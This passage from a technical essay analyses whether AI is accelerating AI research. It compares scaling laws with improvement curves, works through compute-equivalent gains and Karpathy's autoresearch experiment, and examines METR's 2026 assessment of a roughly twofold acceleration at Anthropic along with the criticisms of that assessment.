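| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback.

The dates in the scenarios are worth very little as forecasts because they depend on illustrative values for the gain, the speed at which closure rises and the rate of hardening, none of which has a direct empirical estimate. Every acceleration in the scenarios eventually ends, but only because the model assumes a limit on what a research paradigm can achieve, and a major discovery could move that limit.

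The scenarios also leave out the effect of fixed experiment compute. In all of them, closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves. If agents proposed four times as many experiments with the same number of chips, a smaller fraction of their ideas would get a proper test, and closure could fall. The paper allows for this in principle, since it lists experimental capacity among the possible limits on closure.

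### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The last column of the loop-strength table shows a similar shortfall. If a third of research input comes from labour, a fourfold gain in staff productivity leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold gain about 11 times too weak. Without the adjustment for compute, the shortfall is about 2- to 4-fold. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if compute limits research and productivity gains are modest, but too pessimistic if AI labour can replace experiments or if r is well above 1.

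Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length had changed little over the months up to July 2026. On METR's coding tasks, the equivalent length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least an order of magnitude harder than benchmarks suggest, though he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

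These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do the research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes might still double what a researcher gets done in a day.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running more agents in parallel can solve many problems sooner but adds much less to what AI can do on the hardest problems. If he is right, λ is lower for AI agents than the calculations above assume. For example, if r is 1.3 when λ is 1, then r is only 0.65 when λ is 0.5, and progress slows even with unlimited experiment compute. Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments on large groups of agents, and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result.

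His claim that progress showed no sign of speeding up now conflicts with the roughly twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. However, *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute that speed-up to the company's spending on compute, which grew even faster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a more basic objection to extrapolating from today's loop. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he says that AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026. He expects AI to improve similarly at AI research, because researchers can check the results and AI systems can practise it thousands of times. If so, e could jump within a model generation or two, and an average over the past 16 ECI points would be a poor guide to the next few.

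Patel also estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do about 50 times as much work per week. The supply of chips for experiments wouldn't grow with this extra labour. In the equal-weights example above, 50 times as much labour raises research input about 16-fold if σ is 2, but less than 2-fold if σ is 0.5.

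## Where do the two methods part over constant returns?

Anyone who extends a scaling law or an improvement curve into the future must assume something about returns, usually that they are constant. "Constant returns" means different things in the two methods.

| | Scaling law | Improvement curve |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Compute | The method |
| What stays fixed | The method | The evaluation budget |
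| Meaning of "constant returns" | Each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of reducible loss | Each round of research adds the same gain in score |
| What would refute it | A larger run with the same recipe misses its predicted loss | Later rounds of the same cost add more or less than earlier ones on held-out tasks |

The scaling-law version already allows each gain to require more compute than the last. A straight improvement curve is a much stronger claim if every round uses the same amount of compute, because then a given increase in research compute always produces the same extra gain.

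Suppose each round costs $1,000, and a system's score rises by 5 points whenever its efficiency doubles. If the score follows a straight line, rising by 5 points per round, then every $1,000 doubles efficiency. But if r, the returns to research, is 1, efficiency doubles only when cumulative research doubles. If the developer had spent $1,000 before the first round, the first four rounds would then add 5, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.6 points, for a total of 11.6, compared with 20 on the straight line.

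If r is 1, the curve would stay straight only if each round doubled the developer's total spending so far. A curve plotted against dates or version numbers can therefore look straight because the research budget is growing very fast. Plotting the score against cumulative spending avoids this problem.

The held-out results for AIDE² provide a rough test of whether scores rise in a straight line. If the MLE-Bench score had kept rising at the pace of the first 47 proposals, AIDE₈₅ would have scored about 0.772. It scored 0.722, roughly three standard errors lower. It also fell below the line on the other three benchmarks, though the ALE-Bench shortfall of 66 points was only slightly larger than the comparison's standard error of about 55. One run can't establish how research returns behave in general, but these results give no reason to expect a straight line.

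### Turning a better score into a larger budget

The compute-equivalent gain connects the two methods. Take an old agent that scores 0.60 with $10 per task and gains 0.05 each time its budget doubles. A new agent scores 0.70 with the same $10. The old agent would need two doublings, or $40, to catch up, so the new one is worth a fourfold budget. In general:

gain = 2^((s_new − s_old)/k)

Here s_new and s_old are the two scores at the same budget, and k is how much the old agent's score rises each time its budget doubles. The improvement curve gives the difference in scores, but measuring k requires testing the old agent at several budgets. If k were 0.04, the same lead would be equivalent to multiplying the old agent's budget by 5.7. If k were 0.06, the multiplier would be only 3.2.

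The conversion fails if the old agent levels off. Suppose it scores 0.65 with $20 but can never get above 0.69. It can't reach 0.70 on any budget, so the compute-equivalent gain doesn't exist. A researcher who had tested the old agent only at $10 and $20 would still have calculated a fourfold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note that the gain may be undefined when a method reaches a plateau.

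AIDE₀ may be a real case. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ beat it by 254 points at $5 per attempt. Raising AIDE₈₅'s limit to $20 added only 68 points, or 34 per doubling. If AIDE₀ improved at the same rate, it would need about 180 times its budget, or nearly $900 per attempt, to match AIDE₈₅'s score at $5. But in the tests by Srikanth and colleagues, AIDE₀'s prompts often grew too long for the model even at $20, so it probably couldn't spend $900.

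Even when the conversion works, it can give two answers. Suppose the new agent in the first example gains 0.10 per doubling instead of 0.05. The old agent still needs $40 to match what the new one does with $10, a fourfold gain. But the new agent needs $5 to match what the old one does with $10, a twofold gain. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the new agent's advantage grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, and use "multiplier" for its value at one budget.

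Speedruns don't require estimating k. They fix the score and measure how long each method takes to reach it, so on the same hardware the gain is the old time divided by the new time. METR (2026) recommends public contests of this kind for comparing what agents contribute with what people had achieved before. However, a speedrun measures the gain at only one level of performance, and the gain may differ for a better model.

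### Gains that grow with scale

A fourfold gain measured at $10 is much more useful if it also holds at $1,000. Researchers often assume that it does. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2025 to compare models across benchmarks, a better recipe adds the same amount to the score at every training budget. They acknowledge that a better recipe might instead raise scores more at larger budgets. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues tried fits in which the scaling exponents improved over time, and judged this kind of progress negligible.

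Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by experiment. They compared Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted these laws for the reducible loss R at training compute C:

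Transformer: R = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: R = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Both designs have constant returns in the scaling-law sense, because each doubling of compute cuts reducible loss by a fixed percentage, 6.2% for the Transformer and 4.5% for the LSTM. Since the LSTM improves more slowly, the ratio of the compute it needs to what the Transformer needs grows as the target loss falls, from 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at 2.5.

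If the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, setting their losses equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to:

C^(b/a − 1)

Here C is the compute used by the new method. With the fitted exponents, the power of C is about 0.39, so ten times the compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If a and b were equal, the power would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale.

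Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, a further 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla's better split between model size and data, and 2.6-fold to changes that help equally at every scale. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same research could yield only a 20-fold gain.

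The better split is an example of a change that looks pointless in small experiments, because by the paper's formula it saves only about 7% of compute at 10¹⁸ operations.

A plausible reason the 2024 study missed all this is that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so later models also tended to be larger. If some gains came from using the new designs at larger scales, a fit to published models can easily attribute them to the passage of time. An experiment that varies compute and design separately avoids this problem.

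The small runs are convincing evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales. How much the advantage grows at the frontier is much less certain. The extrapolation goes more than 10,000 times beyond the experiments, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that extending a curve by a factor of just 300 can change the predicted compute by a factor of 14 or more. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large scale than Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

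The gains from most of the smaller changes that the team tested didn't depend on scale. An early Transformer recipe and a modern one had almost the same scaling exponent, 0.089 compared with 0.093. The gains from four of these changes, measured separately, multiply to 3.55-fold, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as a model with none. An old component may hurt a modern model more than it hurt the model it was designed for, so testing components one at a time overstates what each contributed.

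Improvement curves can be wrong in the same way. If ten rounds of research each produce a 10% gain when tested separately against the starting version, multiplying the gains gives a 2.6-fold improvement that the combined system may not have. Comparing the last version directly with the first avoids this problem.

### Progress that depends on the starting point

When gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old method the researcher uses as the reference. Suppose a developer keeps using the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and changes only the training budget, increasing it each year at the historical rate.

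The Gundlach team's calculation gives an algorithmic gain that grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The developer has found nothing new since the first year, so the 63% comes from an old invention becoming more valuable as the budget grows. Progress would stop if the budget stopped growing, so anyone who treated the 63% as the yearly output of research would wrongly expect it to continue.

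Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the factor of 2 may be wrong. One study it cites estimates the mixture-of-experts gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations, and another at 20-fold for 10²⁰. The studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. If so, the example would show some growth against either reference, all of it still due to the larger budget.

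Forethought also uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate progress at a fixed scale. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew at the historical rate, but only 155-fold for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

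This affects Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of loop strength. They infer how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ability from how much extra training compute raises it, which assumes the two are interchangeable. If part of a measured efficiency gain works only with more compute, a company on a fixed budget gets a smaller rise in ability and has a weaker loop than the estimate implies. Cunningham and colleagues recognise this and ask companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

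They illustrate the difference with two simple formulas. In the usual model, ability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme alternative, ability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only up to the level that the compute can support. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100 in both models. Raising A again to 20 doubles ability to 200 in the first model but leaves it at 100 in the second. If the developer then doubles T to 20, ability in the second model rises from 100 to 400.

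The algorithms from the second round of research account for half of the 400, because doubling T without them would have raised ability only to 200. An improvement curve drawn at T = 10 would nevertheless show no gain from that round.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an experiment with autoresearch, which gives an AI agent one training script and one number to improve. The agent edits the script and trains a small language model for five minutes. If the model's loss on validation data falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it reverts the edit and tries another. The agent doing the improving never changes, but the project is a clear example of a search under a fixed budget followed by a test at a larger one.

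The five-minute time limit lets the agent fairly compare very different changes, including changes to model size. It also ties the results to the hardware, since a faster chip can do more training in that time, so the autoresearch documentation warns that users can't compare results across different machines.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days on a 12-layer model and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a 24-layer model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that this cut the time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12, assuming the same hardware for both times.

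The larger test is a serious check. Runs on the leaderboard of nanochat, the project that hosts this contest, use eight GPUs. If the five-minute trials each used one similar GPU, the final run used more than 170 times as much compute as a trial. The gain also added to a lot of earlier tuning, which had already brought the record below the 3.04 hours of nanochat's first entry in late January.

But a gain that persists at a larger scale may have changed in size. Checking this would require the compute-equivalent gain on the 12-layer model too. If the changes were worth a factor of 1.3 there, they lost most of their value at the larger scale. If they were worth 1.05, they became more valuable. Both cases would count as successful transfer, but they would lead to opposite predictions for a 48-layer model.

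The test also can't catch changes that fail in five minutes but would help at scale. Karpathy retested everything the agent kept, so he could catch changes that help in five minutes and fail at scale, but he never tried the 680 or so rejected edits on the larger model. Giving each of them a 1.8-hour run on eight GPUs would have taken nearly 10,000 GPU-hours.

The New Guard describes another user's session of 33 experiments in which wider models beat deeper ones. Models with five or six layers did worse because each training step took longer, so they completed fewer steps in five minutes. The early record-holders on the nanochat leaderboard, which had hours to train, used 24 and 26 layers. An agent that searched only with five-minute runs could conclude that adding layers makes models worse.

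In the same session, SwiGLU, an activation function common in large language models, lost to a simpler alternative. Gundlach and colleagues had found SwiGLU 1.17 times as efficient as GeLU, an older function. The two results don't strictly conflict, because SwiGLU faced different rivals and one test limited time while the other counted operations. But they show that even a standard component can lose to an alternative in a short test.

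Nanochat's rules are meant to prevent the first kind of mistake by accepting only improvements that work at different depths. A similar rule would be valuable for self-improving agents, whose developers usually select changes at one budget. For example, AIDE²'s loop could retest every tenth rejected rewrite with four times the money. This would cost about 40% more than testing the rejected rewrites once, and would give some idea of how many useful rewrites are rejected because they were tested on a small budget.

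### When the ranking reverses

Some methods become harmful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines removing low-quality text before training, a standard way to get more from a small budget. According to Forethought's summary, the paper claims that filtering helps at small scales but less as compute increases, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A likely reason is that a small training run needs only the best text, while a large one exhausts it and can still learn something from the rest.

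Suppose filtering gives a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ operations, and that this gain falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain is then 1.33 at 10¹⁹ and 0.89 at 10²⁰. A gain below 1 is a loss, so filtering at 10²⁰ wastes about a tenth of the training budget. An improvement curve measured at 10¹⁸ would still show filtering as one of the year's largest gains.

Developers sometimes make a model scale badly on purpose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering training data to weaken models in a chosen domain. It measures the effect as the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, the reverse of the usual conversion. The filtered models had a smaller scaling exponent in that domain, so they fell further behind as compute grew. A test on small models would therefore have understated how well the filtering worked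 on larger ones.

Gains can also shrink as the underlying model gets stronger. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that HarnessX, a system that rewrites agents' harnesses, raised scores by 14.5% on average and by up to 44%, with the largest gains for the weakest models. A strong model may already work around the faults that a better harness fixes. These figures are probably too high, because the HarnessX team measured the gains on the same tasks it used for optimisation. However, AIDE² showed a similar pattern on MLE-Bench, where the new harness made little difference to the strongest model tested.

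Reinforcement learning, by contrast, probably becomes more valuable with scale. A model can learn from rewarded successes only if it sometimes succeeds, so training a very weak model this way may teach it almost nothing. Forethought considers it likely that the value grows strongly with scale, but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. Nobody has measured how reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain changes with compute, and doing so would be hard because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

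Sunehag offers a strict standard that doesn't require choosing a budget. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can reach, with no more work, so its compute-equivalent gain never falls below 1. A team can apply this standard by testing both systems at small, medium and large budgets. If their performance curves cross, neither system dominates.

### One series with three explanations

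Suppose a developer releases one model a year and quadruples the training budget each time:

| Year | Training budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 40 |
| 1 | 4 units | 50 |
| 2 | 16 units | 60 |
| 3 | 64 units | 70 |

A scaling curve fits these results perfectly, at 5 points per doubling of compute. But we can't tell from the series whether the recipe stayed the same, and at least three different histories would produce the same series.

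In the first, the developer never changes the recipe, and each doubling of compute adds 5 points. In the second, a doubling adds only 3 points, and a better recipe each year adds another 4 points at every budget. In the third, the original recipe gains 3 points per doubling, and in year 1 the developer switches to one that gains 5 but is no better than the original at 1 unit of compute.

Retraining the newest recipe on the smallest budget and the oldest recipe on the largest budget tells them apart:

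| History | Newest recipe on 1 unit | Oldest recipe on 64 units | Gain from new recipe on 1 unit | Gain from new recipe on 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only compute grows | 40 | 70 | 1 times | 1 times |
| Recipes improve at every scale | 52 | 58 | 16 times | 16 times |
| The new recipe helps only at scale | 40 | 58 | 1 times | 16 times |

The gains in the last two columns are compute-equivalent. In the second and third histories, for example, the oldest recipe would need 1,024 units to score 70, which is 16 times as many as the newest recipe used.

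In the first history, the two methods agree. The scaling fit attributes the whole rise to compute, and an improvement curve measured on 1 unit stays flat at 40.

The scaling fit is wrong in the second history because it attributes gains from better recipes to compute. If the developer stopped improving the recipe and quadrupled the budget again, the fit would predict a score of 80, but the real score would be 76. If the developer instead kept the budget fixed and improved the recipe by as much as last time, the fit would predict no change from 70, but the real score would be 74. The improvement curve is correct for this history, rising by 4 points a year from 40 to 52.

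In the third history, the improvement curve is the misleading one. It is flat at 40, as in the first history, so a researcher who looked only at 1-unit runs would conclude that the recipes had never improved. The scaling fit correctly predicts the newest recipe's next score, but the developer can't tell from it that the switch in year 1 mattered.

Training the oldest recipe on 64 units would take as much compute as training the newest model did. A smaller test is to train the oldest and newest recipes each on 1 unit and again on 4, for a total of 10 units. The newest recipe's lead would be 0 points at both budgets in the first history and 12 at both in the second. In the third, it would grow from 0 to 4. However, random variation between runs could hide a 4-point lead, and a recipe that starts to help only at 16 units would show no lead in this test.

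## Can faster progress be told apart from growing compute inside an AI company?

A company's training, experiment and inference compute all grow while it adopts new methods, and nobody can rerun a year of its research with the previous year's compute. Measuring the effect of the methods therefore requires estimating what each kind of compute contributed and subtracting it. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

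METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output, staff surveys and the company's spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

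METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

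### How AECI measures the pace

The ECI and AECI put old and new models on one scale by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate these values together from the models' results. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

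Each one-unit rise in θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7 if a = 1. A steady rise in ability is therefore a straight line on the index, while percentages can make it look like an acceleration. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

However, a step from 150 to 160 needn't be as hard to achieve, or as useful, as a step from 130 to 140. The pace also depends on the choice of benchmarks. METR warns that AECI may overstate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It also says AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

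Once each model has a score, a change of pace at time t_b can be written as:

S(t) = S_b + v × (t − t_b), before the change

S(t) = S_b + k × v × (t − t_b), after the change

S_b is the score at the time of the change, v is the pace before the change in points per year, and k is the acceleration. METR dates the change to October 2025 and estimates k at 1.9.

A single jump is easy to mistake for a change of pace. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a pace of about 13.6 points per year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above that line. The table compares a single jump of that size with a lasting 1.9-fold acceleration, assuming both start from the old line in October 2025.

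| Time since October 2025 | Gain on the old trend | Gain with one jump of 5.8 points | Gain at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |

After six months, the two explanations differ by only 0.3 points, so nobody could have told them apart in April. By October, they differ by 6.4 points. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, didn't help distinguish them. It was only about 1 point above the old line, but Anthropic excluded it from the calculation because it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the company's frontier.

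METR could look further because it had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. thezvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change, but that the internal models rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

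The internal models are the best evidence that the faster pace lasted beyond April, but there are only a few of them, and each score is uncertain. In Epoch AI's table for the industry-wide ECI, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. That range spans about nine points, or nearly eight months of progress at 13.6 points per year. Errors of this size tend to average out over many models, but with only three or four recent models, they can easily make a new trend look steeper or flatter than it is.

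Adding internal models also makes it important to date every model the same way. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after training ends. If a researcher dates the old models by their release and the newest by the end of training, the last 12 months of the chart will contain 15 months of progress. Progress would appear to be 1.25 times as fast even if its pace had not changed.

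Part of the rise in AECI may also come from newer models using more tokens per question. METR had data on how much agents spent on AECI's tasks, so it could check for this, but the 1.9-fold figure compares models over time without holding cost fixed.

### How slow was the old pace?

An acceleration of 1.9 can come from fast recent progress or from a slow baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the old pace was 13.6 points per year, the new one is about 26. If the company's normal pace had been 16, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.6.

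Epoch AI's April 2026 test gives one reason to think that the baseline mixes two speeds. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, its own mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than asking which curve fits best, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly.

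The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, and their main conclusions held in all four. In one of them, they filled in the days between record-breaking releases with a straight line, so that a developer who released models more often wouldn't appear to progress faster.

On three of the measures, separating reasoning models from ordinary models gave the best predictions. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

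Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, which was 11 months into METR's 19-month baseline. Suppose the company's pace rose 2.5-fold then and hasn't changed since. The average pace over the baseline would be:

(11 × 1 + 8 × 2.5) / 19 ≈ 1.63

That is 1.63 times the original pace, so the unchanged pace after October 2025 would look like an acceleration of about 1.5 times (2.5/1.63). The apparent acceleration would be 1.4 times with a twofold rise and 1.6 times with a threefold rise.

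This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's figures describe the whole industry and Anthropic's own change may have been smaller. But it shows that much of the measured acceleration could have happened before October 2025, when AI systems were doing much less of Anthropic's research. METR allows for something similar, saying that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. A figure of 2 or 3 is harder to explain this way.

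WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures on which progress didn't accelerate. It is also the closest to a test with a fixed evaluation budget, because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI offers two explanations unrelated to that budget. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't establish that progress disappears once spending is fixed.

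Epoch AI's test can't confirm or refute METR's finding, because Epoch AI published it in April, before Anthropic had trained Models 2, 3 and 4. The two also measure different things. The industry-wide ECI frontier follows the best public model from any developer, so it wouldn't move any faster if Anthropic doubled its own pace by catching up with a rival.

### Could training compute explain it?

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but training compute could still have contributed to progress. If a company's training compute grows fivefold every year and each doubling adds the same number of points to the score, then compute adds the same number of points each year. This raises the score in both periods without making the line any steeper.

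Some critics of the report objected that growth in Anthropic's abilities seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. They overlooked that fast growth in spending can't explain an acceleration unless the growth itself speeds up. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, describes the critics' arguments in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, among those sceptical of the results.

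Suppose growth in training compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and better methods supplied the other half. If methods kept improving at the same pace, compute's contribution would have to rise 2.8-fold for the overall rate of progress to rise 1.9-fold, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 90-fold a year, because 5^2.8 is about 90.

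Anyone with access to the company's training records would notice that, so METR's confidence on this point is believable even though the public can't see the figures. A smaller change could still have contributed a little. For example, if growth had gone from fivefold to tenfold a year, the total pace would have risen about 1.2-fold.

If Anthropic adopted methods that help more at larger scale, steady growth in training compute would also speed up progress, but much of that speedup would disappear if the compute budget stopped growing.

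If training compute didn't speed up, then everything else had to speed up by more than 1.9-fold. The amount depends on how much of the old progress came from compute:

| Share of earlier progress from training compute | Necessary speed-up in the rest |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 4.0 times |

METR writes, roughly, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because progress depends partly on scaling compute and research has diminishing returns. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one, and METR thinks that input is AI.

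### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

According to Infobae, METR estimates with a lot of uncertainty that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are less important, although there are signs that this will change soon.

The most striking evidence comes from informal Slack polls, in which staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

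The 12-fold figure could still be consistent with a doubling of progress. Suppose labour makes up a third of research input and can partly replace compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Twelve times as much labour then raises research input by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, which matches the top row of the table above. If training compute supplied half of the old progress, labour would need to make up about 41% of research input. But staff may be greatly overestimating their productivity. If they are really four times as productive, research input rises only 1.6-fold.

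Code output gives a less subjective figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that the code is no longer than it needs to be. Kwa presents it as a personal opinion that others at METR don't share.

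Estimates of how much coding agents raise a researcher's output depend on the assumptions behind them. In a simple model where coding makes up a third of research work, eight times as much useful code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If coding makes up a fifth, output rises only 1.5-fold. If agents also write twice as many lines for the same result, an eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in useful code, and the two gains fall to 1.6-fold and 1.3-fold.

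Even a perfect measure of staff productivity wouldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. Ball points out that Anthropic's agents use inference compute when they write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results, and every leading developer has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Training compute was already growing fast, but spending on research agents started from a very low level, so its growth could well have contributed to a change in the pace of progress.

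This is the strongest form of the compute objection, but it doesn't contradict METR's estimate. If a company makes faster progress because it spends much more on running AI researchers, both AI and compute are speeding it up. When the inference budget stops growing, progress should stay fast if most of the gain comes from better models, but slow down if it comes from running many more agents.

Suppose a company could measure the pace of its research with an old model and a new one, each at last year's inference budget and at this year's:

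| Model that does the research | Last year's inference budget | This year's inference budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New model | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The pace rises from 1.0 to 1.9. The larger budget adds 0.2 (22% of the rise) with the old model and 0.5 (56%) with the new one. Both are fair answers to how much compute contributed, because a better model makes better use of extra compute. The company's history contains only the 1.0 and the 1.9, so nobody can work out either answer from the history alone. Swap tests solve the same problem for improvers.

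Anthropic could fill in the other two cells for part of its research. It could give some teams last year's model with this year's compute budget and other teams the new model with last year's compute budget, then compare their progress over a few months. Research is slow and unpredictable, so the company would need many teams or well-defined projects to get a clear result. The comparison would also slow some of its research, so it probably won't volunteer to do this.

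Growth in experiment compute could also explain faster progress. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also concerns future progress, so it doesn't rule out experiment compute as a cause of past progress. If anything, a company with plenty of experiment compute may have added much of it recently, which could have sped up its research too.

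Ball also distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. He thinks METR's findings are undeniably good evidence for weak recursion but almost no evidence for strong recursion, since people probably choose most of the tasks. METR's interviews support this reading for now. But weak recursion can be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration depends only on how much each better AI model raises total research effort, whether or not people stay in charge.

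### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk without restriction.

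The redacted material includes a detailed description of METR's data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

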